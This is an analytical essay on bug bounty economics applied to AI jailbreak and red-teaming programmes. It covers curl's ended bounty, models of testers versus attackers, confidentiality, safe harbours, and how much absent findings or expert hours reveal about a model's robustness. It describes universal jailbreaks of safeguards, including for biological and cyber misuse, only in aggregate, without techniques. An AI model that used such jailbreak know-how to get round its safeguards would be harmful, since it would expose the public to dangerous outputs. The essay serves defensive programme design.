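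The project behind curl, a free tool for transferring data, ended its bounty for reported flaws. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations. From April 2019, the bounty paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. More than 15% of reports used to describe a real flaw, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%, so the team had to read more than 20 reports for each real flaw.

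Stenberg tried milder remedies first. According to the news site LWN, he required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. The bounty ended on January 31, 2026, because of "too strong incentives" to invent problems, according to curl's documentation as quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

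Reports fell at first. But in April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) described about twice as many as in 2025, with 15–16% of them confirmed, although curl still paid nothing. The end of the bounty may not explain the better quality, because maintainers of many other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, and AI tools were improving at the same time. Money alone doesn't explain the original flood either, since HackerOne's figures showed no comparable rise at Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties.

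Better reports haven't reduced the work. Stenberg later wrote that curl was receiving more than one report a day and that he spent almost all his time on them. He also sees very detailed duplicates, perhaps because people using similar tools find the same flaws.

Other organisations kept their bounties but made reporting harder. GitHub announced stricter standards in *Raising the bar* in May 2026, including a working demonstration of each flaw, after a sharp rise in submissions that showed no real security impact. Bugcrowd now bans accounts that submit ten or more invalid reports and checks people's identities before they can report to programmes it manages. Oyama and colleagues report that Immunefi, a bounty platform, limits new testers to one report every 24 hours until they earn their first payment, and that Cantina, another platform, takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the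 report is spam.

Larger bounties require larger deposits to deter people from gambling on them. With an average award of $15,000 and a writing cost of $5, a deposit of about $780 would be needed to discourage reports with less than a 5% chance of acceptance. With an average award of $500, about $21 would be enough. Cantina refunds deposits when it rejects a report made in good faith, but a tester still needs the cash and has to trust the reviewers. Stenberg decided against a submission fee for curl partly because it would have kept out some people with real flaws to report.

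AI developers have an advantage in screening reports because a jailbreak report can contain the exact inputs. Software can rerun them and grade the answers before anyone reads the report, so rejecting a false claim can take little staff time. This works best for a fixed set of questions and less well for a new kind of harm that only a specialist can judge.

### When a heavier burden on testers pays off

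Rules that deter worthless reports also discourage testers with real ones. Oyama and colleagues study whether the organiser gains overall, using Gal-Or and colleagues' model of a race between testers and attackers. They add a fixed cost of taking part, which represents burdens such as proofs and deposits, and a cost to the organiser of handling reports. Attackers avoid the cost of taking part because they don't report anything.

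Expert testers join until the expected payoff from searching, net of effort, equals the burden f. In the main example, each tester's effort then equals √f. When Oyama and colleagues raise f from 0.1285 to 0.1750, in the model's units, and keep the bounty fixed, the number of experts falls from 25.81 to 8.79. Those who remain work 17% harder because they face fewer rivals, but total effort falls by 60%, from 9.25 to 3.68.

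Attackers then win more often, and the organiser is worse off by 1.177 after saving on bounties but before counting the cost of handling reports. The researchers assume that the number of reports rises in proportion to total effort, with a handling cost of β per unit of effort. The organiser therefore saves β(9.25 − 3.68), or about 5.58β, on handling. This saving equals the loss when β is 1.177/5.58, or about 0.211, so the rule helps the organiser only when β is higher than that.

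| Handling cost β | Profit with the lighter burden | Profit with the heavier burden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.90 | 35.72 | −1.18 |
| 0.20 | 35.05 | 34.99 | −0.06 |
| 0.40 | 33.20 | 34.25 | +1.05 |
| 0.80 | 29.50 | 32.78 | +3.28 |

An organiser can't look up its own β, because β combines the cost of handling a report with the number of reports an hour of searching produces. The threshold also varies widely. It is 0.118 if a successful attack costs the organiser a third as much as in the main example, and 0.849 if it costs more than three times as much. When Oyama and colleagues lower the attackers' gain so that attackers win between 5% and 50% of races, the threshold falls to between 0.03 and 0.20.

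The assumption that no report is worthless matters even more, because it means that every report a rule prevents comes from a tester who was really searching. The platforms introduced their rules to stop people who hardly search at all. If a rule mainly deters those people, the organiser saves more on handling reports and loses less search than the model predicts, so the threshold probably makes such a rule look worse than it is.

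The result also changes if the organiser chooses the best bounty again after the burden rises. With the main example's values, the heavier burden then never increases profit. At a β of 0.20, the organiser raises the bounty from 17.34 to 19.67 but keeps only 42% of its experts, and its costs rise from 14.56 to 14.99. The loss shrinks as β rises and disappears at about 0.302, where the best bounty is so low that nobody joins. An organiser that wants fewer reports saves more by lowering its bounty than by driving testers away with a heavier burden, so it has no use for the burden.

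This argument assumes that the bounty controls the number of reports, but curl received more reports after it stopped paying. Fixed bounties are also realistic for some organisers, since Google's rewards hardly changed for over a decade. Developers that revise their rewards often, as OpenAI has done in 2026, are closer to the version in which the burden doesn't help.

The damage could be hard to notice. In the fixed-bounty example, total search falls, but each remaining expert's chance of being first rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. Oyama and colleagues estimate that an organiser could detect the fall in reports after about 13 events, but would need about 112 to detect the rise in successful attacks.

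They conclude that organisers should prefer filtering out worthless reports to burdening everyone, provided the filter rarely rejects real finds. In the $25,000 example, a filter that wrongly rejected one in ten otherwise acceptable reports would lower the value of a find from $6,600 to $5,880, which is as bad for the tester as 14 more hours of paperwork.

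## Motives other than the bounty, and competing buyers

A tester who doubts that reviewers will accept a report may still search for failures, because some rewards don't depend on reviewers. But searching takes time, and a developer may close the account of someone who attacks its model.

### What bounty hunters want

The most detailed evidence on motives comes from ordinary software. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, began by asking 56 bounty hunters in 2019 to list everything that affected their choices. They condensed the answers into 54 factors, asked 159 hunters to rate each one on a seven-point scale, and interviewed 24 people. Nobody knows whether the step from "very" to "extremely" important is as large as the step below it, so the researchers used only the order in which each person rated the factors.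 They estimated a worth π for every factor, such that a hunter rates factor j above factor k with probability

π_j / (π_j + π_k).

The last column of the table applies this formula to the ten benefits of bounty work.

| Benefit | Worth | Chance that a hunter rates money higher |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.191 | – |
| Learning | 0.170 | 53% |
| Enjoyment or challenge | 0.140 | 58% |
| Legal protection | 0.118 | 62% |
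| Flexible work | 0.095 | 67% |
| Career opportunities | 0.091 | 68% |
| Community | 0.071 | 73% |
| Making others safer | 0.062 | 75% |
| Reputation | 0.048 | 80% |
| Gifts such as merchandise | 0.013 | 94% |

Money is the hunters' strongest motive, with learning close behind. Reputation ranks low, although 14 of the first 56 hunters listed it unprompted. Only four of the 56 listed legal protection, but it ranked fourth when the researchers asked about it directly. Eight of the 24 interviewees said something mattered more to them than money. One interviewee sometimes looked for programmes that pay nothing, because flaws there are easier to find.

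These figures rank motives without putting a dollar value on them, so an organiser can't use them to work out how much learning would replace $1,000 of bounty. The sample also leans towards people who had succeeded, because most of those who rated the factors probably came from a list of hunters with a published report. Anyone who tried bounty work and gave up is missing.

The hunters' main complaints were slow or absent replies (0.130), disappointing decisions about their reports (0.120) and unclear rules on what a programme covers (0.082). Two interviewees said they may keep a possible flaw to themselves to avoid an argument about whether it counts. Prompt replies might therefore bring in some finds more cheaply than a higher bounty would.

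### Why people attack language models

For *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. They held the interviews between December 2022 and January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They approached the most active people in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. The group included research scientists, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Their main motives were curiosity and fun, and to some degree concern about harm. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) quotes a version of the findings that adds professional and social motives.

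Formal red teams for language models barely existed at the time, so few of these people could have been working for a bounty. The interviews show that some people will search unpaid, at least when jailbreaks are easy to find, but they give little evidence of how many would spend weeks on a well-defended model. The recruitment method would also have missed anyone who kept their jailbreaks secret to sell them.

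The professional researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) wanted to fill technical gaps, make models safer or understand what ordinary users were doing. Some were responding to their organisations' priorities, and others became interested after entering a red-teaming competition. A contest may therefore recruit testers who keep working when there is no longer a prize to win.

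### How each motive changes effort

Learning, like enjoyment, lowers the private cost in the entry model because a tester learns even from a failed search. A publication adds to the prize because it usually requires a find, and the same is often true of a job offer. The risk of a lawsuit or an account ban adds to the cost because either can follow any search.

The table applies the large-crowd model to a $35,000 bounty for a hard flaw. Each searcher has a 2% chance of finding it, and the lowest cost of searching is $1,000. The other values are invented.

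| What testers gain or risk besides the bounty | Average number of searchers | Success probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% |
| A publication worth $25,000 to the winner | 19 | 31% |
| The same publication, but the organiser forbids it | 0 | 0% |
| Learning worth $500 to everyone who searches | 36 | 51% |
| The same learning, with a 5% risk of losing an account worth $4,000 | 0 | 0% |

The publication and the learning are each worth $500 on average to someone who searches alone. Learning draws almost twice as many people, because everyone keeps what they learn but searchers have to compete for the publication. The risk of a ban costs $200 on average, which is enough to stop the search because it raises the lowest net cost to $700, the same amount that the bounty alone is worth to a lone searcher.

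Enjoyment also brings in people whom no realistic bounty would attract. A tester with one chance in 1,000 of finding the flaw would need a $1 million bounty to cover a $1,000 cost, but would need no bounty if they valued the enjoyment at $1,000. A thousand such testers, searching independently, would together have a 63% chance of finding the flaw.

A tester motivated only by concern about harm wants the flaw fixed and doesn't mind who finds it. If other testers find it 89% of the time, this tester's work can change the outcome only in the remaining 11%. Such a tester has the most reason to search where they believe nobody else is looking.

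### Confidentiality in biological-risk programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic require testers in their biological-risk programmes to sign confidentiality agreements. The argument for secrecy is that anyone who reads a universal jailbreak can use it at once, and it may keep working until the developer has retrained its safeguards. A successful report also contains the dangerous answers the model gave. If the same technique works on other companies' models, publishing it exposes them too.

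Secrecy can drive testers away even if it prevents misuse. In the example above, no one searches if they can't publish, and the organiser would have to raise the bounty from $35,000 to $60,000 to get them all back. Letting testers publish after a delay might not be enough. If the delay halved the publication's value, the bounty would still have to rise by more than $2,500 before anyone searched.

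Confidentiality can also keep a warning from the people who need it. Longpre and colleagues, in their work on FLARE-AI, describe researchers who had found flaws affecting several developers and wanted to know where to report them. Anthropic's agreement, read literally, seems to stop a tester from warning a rival developer about the same weakness.

When reports are kept secret, other testers also lose a source of training. Eighteen of the 24 hunters whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed learned from published reports, and hunters ranked access to such reports third among 13 features of bounty platforms. Yet they ranked a programme's willingness to publish only 12th among 15 reasons for choosing it. An organiser can therefore keep its reports secret without losing many testers.

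*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that outsiders can't judge how fairly developers treat reports. It counts six rewarded flaws in OpenAI's public safety programme, with a recent average payout of $250. The author thinks the most likely reason for these low figures is that the systems are already fairly robust, but can't rule out a shortage of testers or a reluctance to pay. The author wants developers to publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, without details that would help an attacker.

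Developers have a strong reason to keep a working biological jailbreak secret, but a much weaker one to withhold facts about the programme. The number of active testers, their hours and the share of reports accepted would help an attacker very little. Developers could release those figures without giving up control of the techniques.

### Legal protection and account bans

People who test released models without an invitation can lose access to them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading developers' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. Some researchers had lost their accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

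The paper proposes that developers make two commitments, which it calls a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a developer would promise not to take action against people who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. The technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. A developer could let trusted universities or non-profits decide which accounts qualify, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

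Even if a company promised not to sue researchers, they could still lose their accounts, which many need for their other work. The US Department of Justice's 2022 guidance that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research doesn't stop a company from closing their accounts either.

According to Longpre and colleagues, many researchers wait for others to go first, and some choose milder tests than they otherwise would. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it can't show how much less testing developers get as a result. But if testers choose harmless topics out of fear, a count of active testers would overstate how much attention the most dangerous flaws get.

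Sixteen of the 24 software bounty hunters whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed thought programmes without legal protection were risky, and six would not consider joining one. Yet hunters ranked legal threats 15th of 16 challenges. Both can be true if hunters mostly avoid programmes that might sue them.

Developers offered some researchers approved access in 2024, but Longpre and colleagues considered this inadequate because companies chose whom to admit and the schemes were underfunded. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran private bounties for universal jailbreaks, but these don't protect applicants who are turned down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have worked with the FLARE-AI team on a shared reporting system, which makes it easier to report a flaw but doesn't protect the account used to find it.

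Zhou and Hui (2026), in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, list Amazon, GitHub and Tesla among the companies whose bounty terms include a safe harbour, but note that many others have none. Even when there is one, AI testers may not know whether it protects them, since a typical clause covers only people who comply with the bounty policy, and many policies don't mention AI flaws.

### When a tester could attack instead

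A tester who finds a flaw can also sell it, use it or publish it. Zhou and Hui cite accounts of frustrated researchers who published unpatched software flaws or sold them to brokers. Uber once paid $100,000 to a hacker who was extorting it, although the highest reward listed in its public programme was $10,000.

Their model has one firm, one flaw, and a group of outsiders, whom they call hackers. Each outsider would gain an amount v from misusing the flaw, and v varies between outsiders. The firm loses λ if someone misuses it. The firm decides whether to offer a bounty r, and then the firm and the outsiders choose how hard to search. As in the lottery contest, each party's chance of finding the flaw first is its share of the total effort, but here the total includes an extra amount d, so there is some chance that nobody finds it. An outsider who finds the flaw first reports it if r is at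 least v and misuses it otherwise.

Without a bounty, only people with a high enough v bother to search, and all of them are attackers. A bounty divides outsiders into three groups:

- People who gain too little from misuse to search without a bounty now search and report. Zhou and Hui call them cooperative.
- People who would have attacked, but whose gain from misuse is no more than the bounty, switch to reporting. These are the "coopetitive" hackers.
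- People who gain more from misuse than the bounty pays still attack. These are the competitive hackers.

The firm benefits in two ways. It faces fewer attackers, which Zhou and Hui call attack diversion. Outsiders also take over part of the work of finding the flaw before the remaining attackers do, which they call protection delegation. Attack diversion can justify a bounty even if the firm's own staff are much better than outsiders at searching for flaws.

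But the firm has to offer everyone the same sum. Suppose misuse would cost the firm $100,000, and two would-be attackers would each gain $60,000. Suppose also that searching costs the firm a fifth of what the same amount of searching costs an outsider, and that d is negligible. The table, calculated from Zhou and Hui's formulas, shows what happens when the firm offers $60,000 and people who would never have attacked also join.

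| Situation | Chance of misuse | Chance that the firm pays the bounty | Firm's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bounty | 11% | 0% | $21,360 |
| Bounty, two would-be attackers | 0% | 18% | $19,835 |
| Bounty, with five more testers | 0% | 19% | $21,065 |
| Bounty, with 20 more testers | 0% | 20% | $21,427 |

The total cost covers misuse, bounties and the firm's own searching. The extra testers make the firm more likely to pay for a flaw its staff could have found cheaply, and they push it to search harder to avoid paying. With 14 or more of them, the firm does better without a bounty, although dropping it brings back an 11% chance of misuse. A firm that cares more about security than about cost should therefore welcome the extra testers.

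The result also depends on how much misuse costs the firm. If the loss were $200,000 instead of $100,000, the $60,000 bounty would be worthwhile no matter how many others joined. Much of the harm from a dangerous jailbreak would fall on the public, so a developer that counts only its own losses could drop a bounty that society would want it to keep. Zhou and Hui similarly conclude that the firm never sets the reward above the socially best level and may set it below.

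A bounty can make the attackers who still prefer misuse work harder, because it leads the firm to search less. In one of Zhou and Hui's numerical examples, with the units read as dollars, two people would gain $210,000 from misuse, 20 would gain $150,000, and the firm offers a $150,000 bounty. If nobody else takes part, their formulas imply that the two remaining attackers increase their effort by 0.3%. The chance of misuse still falls from 71% to 58%, and Zhou and Hui prove that any bounty the firm finds worthwhile improves security.

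They also find that a safe harbour can backfire if it protects attackers too. The firm gains when the safe harbour removes legal risk only for people who report, because misuse then becomes less attractive and a smaller bounty can divert an attacker. If it protects attackers equally, it encourages both bounty hunters and attackers to search, and a firm that is good at finding its own flaws may be worse off. Amazon reduces this danger by requiring bounty hunters to identify their accounts while testing. AI developers could do something similar, since people already need accounts to use their hosted models. The approved research accounts that Longpre and colleagues propose would separate declared testers from everyone else.

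### What changes when the flaw is a jailbreak

As in Zhou and Hui's model, people who find jailbreaks should include some who report them and some who attack, and a bounty should attract some people who would never have attacked. The model also assumes that a finder must either report a flaw or misuse it, which fits jailbreaks much less well. In the model, the firm fixes the flaw as soon as it receives a report, so the finder can no longer misuse it. A tester who reports a jailbreak can keep using it until the developer finds a remedy.

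Suppose misusing a jailbreak is worth $40,000 to its finder and the bounty is $25,000. A finder who has to choose will misuse it. If the finder can do both, and the eventual fix halves the value of misuse, doing both brings in $45,000, so the finder reports the jailbreak and misuses it too. The developer then pays the bounty without preventing all the harm. A larger bounty doesn't solve this unless the developer can withhold payment from people who misuse or share what they found. This strengthens the case for confidentiality agreements, though they bind only those who sign them, and a developer may struggle to prove who leaked a technique.

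Because a jailbreak can be copied, a seller can supply the same one to several buyers, each of whom can pass it on, and a free public post would remove most of the reason to pay. The people Inie and colleagues studied belonged to a community that posted most of its jailbreaks openly, and developers also used those posts. Many testers who don't report a jailbreak may be more likely to publish it for fun or recognition than to sell it. Some may publish because they don't know where to report. Longpre and colleagues found in their FLARE-AI consultations that many researchers were unaware of existing reporting options, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

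Private programmes probably divert few attackers. Someone tempted to sell a biological jailbreak is unlikely to submit their name and professional history to a developer and wait for approval. Private programmes therefore mainly add searching by people who would not have caused harm. A paid channel open to anyone would be more likely to change an attacker's mind. Anthropic opened a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks in 2025, but according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, it didn't explicitly promise a reward.

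To set a bounty that competes with other buyers, a developer would need to know what those buyers pay. Zhou and Hui assume the values of misuse in their examples and treat the distribution of those values as public knowledge. They suggest that a black-market price could stand in for the typical value, but the price of a software flaw may be a poor guide to the price of a jailbreak, which buyers can copy and resell. The surveys don't provide this information either, since none of the 54 factors in the study by Akgul and colleagues concerns offers from other buyers. The closest evidence is one interviewee's remark that exploiting flaws becomes more attractive after frustrating experiences with bounty programmes.

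## What a programme without findings shows about a model

An organiser receives no report from a tester who never logged in, one who searched for a month without success, or one who found a jailbreak and sold it to someone else. When a programme ends with no accepted reports, the model may have no flaw of the kind the bounty covers, or too few people may have looked for one. The size of the bounty affects which explanation is more likely, because it influences how many people think the search is worthwhile.

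### How silence changes the odds

In the large-crowd model of Gersbach and colleagues, searchers miss an existing flaw with probability e^(−qκ), where q is the find probability and κ the average number of searchers. If the flaw had a probability μ of existing before the programme started, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it exists when nobody has reported it:

μ·e^(−qκ) / (1 − μ + μ·e^(−qκ)).

The numerator is the chance that the flaw exists and everyone misses it. The denominator is the total chance of no findings. The reward V affects the result through κ, because a larger reward draws more searchers. The table uses μ = 0.5, q = 0.1 and a lowest cost c of $1,000.

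| Bounty | Average number of searchers | Chance that they miss an existing flaw | Chance that a flaw remains after no report |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| $25,000 | 5 | 63% | 39% |
| $50,000 | 22 | 11% | 10% |
| $100,000 | 50 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

With a $20,000 reward, a lone searcher expects to earn exactly the $1,000 that searching costs, so nobody searches and the organiser learns nothing from a lack of findings. Raising the reward to $50,000 makes a lack of findings fairly strong evidence that the model has no failure to find.

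A lack of findings is less informative when a model has a good reputation, because fewer testers look for flaws. If everyone initially thinks there is a 40% chance of a flaw, a $25,000 bounty attracts no testers and the estimate stays at 40%. If the initial estimate is 70%, about 12 people search, and when they find nothing, the estimate also falls to 40%.

The formula also assumes that every searcher has some chance of finding the flaw. If an existing flaw has a 50% chance of being one that nothing these searchers would try could reveal, no amount of searching without a finding can lower the table's 50% starting probability of a flaw below one in three.

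### What the organiser can't observe

The organiser knows V but not c, and the chance that a flaw remains depends heavily on c. If a $50,000 bounty produces no findings, that chance is 0.7% if the lowest cost is $500, 10% if it is $1,000 and 39% if it is $2,000. At $2,500 nobody searches, so the chance stays at 50%.

Averaging the answers for the possible costs isn't quite right either. Suppose the organiser thinks costs of $1,000 and $2,500 are equally likely. The midpoint of the two answers is 30%, but the correct figure is 36%, because the lack of findings suggests that nobody searched, which raises the probability of the higher cost from 50% to 64%.

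Finders who keep quiet weaken the evidence further. Suppose each of the 22 searchers at $50,000 has a 50% chance of keeping the flaw secret if they find it. If nobody reports the flaw, the chance that it exists is then 25% instead of 10%, and if it does exist, there is about a two-thirds chance that somebody already knows about it. Some finders may stay silent only because they have nowhere to report the flaw, since AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers still need effective channels for reporting jailbreaks.

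Mistaken rejections hide real flaws and discourage testers from searching. If reviewers wrongly reject half of all valid reports and testers know it, a $50,000 bounty produces no more evidence than a $25,000 one with perfect reviewers, and a lack of findings still leaves a 39% chance that the model has a flaw. Strict rules can have a similar effect. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* objects to OpenAI's requirement that some flaws recur at least half the time, since an attacker may need a dangerous answer only once. A programme with that rule can truthfully report no findings even when testers know of a flaw that works 40% of the time.

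### Reading a system's strength from a price

An organiser who can't observe testers' costs may be able to infer them from a market. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. A firm offers a fixed reward for each new flaw and repairs every one that testers report. When the reports stop, Schechter argues, the firm can claim that breaking its system costs at least as much as the reward, because anyone who could have found a flaw for less would have reported it. A sale sets an upper limit. If a tester sells a flaw in a rival's product for $5,000, that product costs at most $5,000 to break, because a criminal could have bought the flaw for the same price.

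To avoid overpaying, the firm can start with a small reward and raise it until somebody reports a flaw. Schechter expects competition to stop the tester with the lowest cost from holding out for long, because a rival will report first once the reward exceeds the rival's own cost.

Searching for a flaw is closer to a gamble than to the purchase at a known price that this reasoning assumes. Suppose each search costs $1,000 and has a 10% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. Finding an existing flaw then takes ten searches on average, or $10,000. But if testers think there is only a 50% chance that the flaw exists, a $20,000 reward attracts nobody, and a $25,000 reward goes unclaimed 63% of the time even when the flaw exists. An unclaimed $25,000 reward is therefore consistent with a cost to break of $10,000, which is what an attacker who knew the flaw existed would expect to spend.

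A rising reward also gives a tester who has found a flaw a reason to delay reporting it. If the reward grows by $100 a day and there is a 1% chance each day that somebody else reports the same flaw, the tester should wait until the reward reaches $10,000. If that chance is 0.1% a day, the tester should wait until it reaches $100,000. The final price therefore depends on how likely others are to report the flaw, and not on the cost of the search, which has already been spent.

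Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, analyses Schechter's market as an auction in which the price rises until a seller accepts it, and raises several other objections:

- Testers have to learn the product before they can find anything to sell. Ozment suggests starting with a high reward to draw them in, which gives up some of the savings from starting low.
- The firm doesn't know how many people are testing. A trusted third party could register them, but should keep the exact number secret so that testers can't easily agree to hold out for more.
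- A firm that advertises a $20,000 level of security must pay $20,000 for every new flaw, however many there turn out to be.
- Customers may take a long list of repaired flaws as a sign of poor quality.

Ozment also discusses the security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that finding flaws may not reduce the total cost of security breaches if the flaws are scattered at random. With flaws scattered that way, a tester has little reason to fear that anyone else will find the same one, so the competition Schechter relies on disappears.

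AI developers would find the repair step particularly difficult. Schechter's lower limit holds only if the firm has fixed every known flaw, and a developer may replace the model before fixing them all. The increases in bounties for universal jailbreaks since 2024 therefore don't measure the price of breaking any one model. Comparing models seems more promising. If an independent body offered the same reward for the same kind of jailbreak in several models at once, the time testers took to claim each reward would help indicate which models were harder to break, provided that testers knew the models equally well.

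### Counting hours instead

An organiser that logs testers' time can measure how much they searched instead of inferring it from the reward. If testers have a small probability λ of finding an existing flaw in each hour of work, they miss it after H hours with probability e^(−λH), which replaces e^(−qκ) in the formula. Testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on Anthropic's private programme of 2024 without finding a universal jailbreak. At the usual 95% standard, that rules out a rate above one find per 1,600 hours for similar testers, though a more skilled group might have a much higher rate.

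A government team has reported far shorter times. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. It compares two models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. The experts needed ten minutes for the earlier model, because a publicly known technique worked, and over seven hours for the later one, because they had to develop a new technique.

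The Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so even before a bounty programme starts, a model is unlikely to be free of flaws. An organiser who put the chance of a flaw at 95% on the basis of that record would still put it at 70% if a $25,000 bounty drew no reports, and at 15% if a $50,000 bounty drew none.

The times vary widely between topics, developers and kinds of access. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given the same month, Xander Davies (2025) of the Institute reports that finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The Institute also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, so a developer can't assume that a more capable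 model will take testers longer to break.

The time to a single first success is a rough measure. If every hour has the same chance of success, then one success after seven hours gives a 95% confidence interval for the true average of about two to 280 hours. On the same assumption, a 40-fold difference between two such times could reflect almost no true difference or one of more than a thousandfold. Skilled work is probably more regular than that, and the need for a new technique is separate evidence that the later model was harder to break. Even so, the Institute would need several testers working independently on each model to give its figures a useful margin of error.

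The times also give reason to doubt that a large unclaimed reward shows a model is hard to break. At $200 an hour, seven hours of an expert's time costs $1,400, a small fraction of the $15,000 to $25,000 that developers were offering for universal jailbreaks in 2024 and 2025. The Institute doesn't name the two models, and its tests may have been easier to pass than the bounties' tests. But if even a few people with that skill had entered the bounty programmes, it would be surprising for rewards of this size to go unclaimed. More likely, they didn't enter, because such experts are rare or mostly have other work.

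Developers have begun to cite expert hours in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and safeguards. In its card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, OpenAI reports that the Institute needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the earlier version, and nobody outside the company had confirmed how much longer the final one would take to break.

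The same card does not state how many hours went into OpenAI's tests of biological safeguards. It reports that experts got the model itself to fail through sustained effort, that a separate classifier caught the relevant failures, and that the final safeguards blocked all the serious jailbreaks that testers had found and OpenAI had verified. This shows that OpenAI dealt with the known attacks. To judge how likely it is that unknown attacks remain, a reader would also need to know how long the experts searched and how long they had gone without finding a new one.

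Other figures count attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which automated attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Results at different budgets show how resistance declines as attackers persist. A single refusal rate doesn't show this. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within eight tries. But automated attempts are hard to convert into human hours, and the card's jailbreak tests leave out safeguards that protect the released product.

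Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution to the card's alignment section, which covers whether the model behaves as intended. The section now states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution applies to jailbreak searches.

### Planting a flaw to attract testers

Instead of raising the bounty, an organiser can insert a flaw on purpose and offer a reward for it. Testers discount the bounty for a real flaw by the chance that it doesn't exist, but they know that the planted one does. If B is the reward for the planted flaw and b is the chance that a searcher finds it, the break-even condition in a very large crowd becomes

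κ·c = V·μ·(1 − e^(−qκ)) + B·(1 − e^(−bκ)).

In this model, anyone who searches has a chance of finding both flaws, so a reward for the planted one also increases the search for the real one. Gersbach and colleagues prove that one planted flaw is enough. The organiser wants only the searching that the reward attracts, and a dollar attracts the most searching when it goes to the planted flaw that is easiest to find. Moving money to that flaw from harder ones would therefore attract at least as much searching.

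The table returns to the example with a 50% chance that the real flaw exists. Nobody would search for $20,000 alone.

| Rewards offered | Average number of searchers | Chance of finding an existing real flaw | Chance that one remains after no report of it | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 for the real flaw | 5 | 37% | 39% | $4,600 |
| $20,000, plus $5,000 for a planted flaw as hard to find as the real one | 9 | 58% | 29% | $8,700 |
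| $20,000, plus $5,000 for a planted flaw that every searcher finds | 12 | 70% | 23% | $12,000 |

On average, the organiser still pays the full cost of the extra searching. An ordinary bounty of about $34,300 would attract the same 12 searchers for the same $12,000. Planting a flaw only reduces the largest sum the organiser has to promise.

Planting a flaw therefore helps when the organiser wants more searching than its budget can attract through rewards for real flaws alone. According to Gersbach and colleagues, this happens when the organiser values real flaws highly, when such flaws are likely to exist, or when the budget is small. In their two-tester example, scaled to dollars, searching costs each tester between $0 and $10,000, and a real flaw is worth $20,000 to the organiser. The flaw has a 50% chance of existing, and if it exists, each tester who searches has a 50% chance of finding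 it. With a budget of $5,000 and no planted flaw, testers search if it costs them at most $1,212, and the organiser gains $882 on average. The best plan moves about $1,600 of the budget to a planted flaw that anyone who looks is certain to find. Testers then search at costs up to $2,222, and the organiser's average gain rises to $1,111. The paper gives about $2,143 for the planted flaw, which is slightly too high. With a budget above $9,412, planting a flaw no longer helps.

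Large AI developers can probably afford to promise more money, so this advantage matters less to them than to a small organisation. Another weakness of the model, for organisations of any size, is that it assumes a tester who starts searching puts in the full effort. Real testers can collect the money for an easy planted flaw and leave. A harder flaw would keep them working longer but would attract fewer of them.

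Testers must also believe that the planted flaw is there. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that the organiser publish a cryptographic commitment before the search. This works like a sealed envelope: the organiser can't alter the contents and reveals them at the end. A notary could do the same job. A zero-knowledge proof would let testers verify at the start that the flaw exists without learning where it is, but such proofs are still difficult to produce for practical software and would probably be harder still for a language model's behaviour. The organiser could also cheat by having an accomplice claim the reward. Ozment considers a similar trick, in which a firm has a proxy report a planted flaw to reset a reward that has grown too large. A trusted third party that holds the money and checks who collects it would make this harder.

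### Planting flaws to check the search

Planted flaws can also show whether anyone is looking for flaws. Gersbach and colleagues suggest using them as entry checks or milestones, which would show how many testers are active and how far they have got. They also suggest that reviewers prioritise reports from people who have found a planted flaw.

If nobody finds an easy planted flaw, the organiser should give little weight to the lack of other reports. It is riskier to conclude that the lack of other reports is reassuring because someone did find the planted flaw. In the $25,000 programme, with about five searchers on average, a planted flaw that half of them would find has a 90% chance of being found, while a real flaw, which only one searcher in ten would find, has a 37% chance. An organiser who treated the planted flaw as representative would be far too confident in the model.

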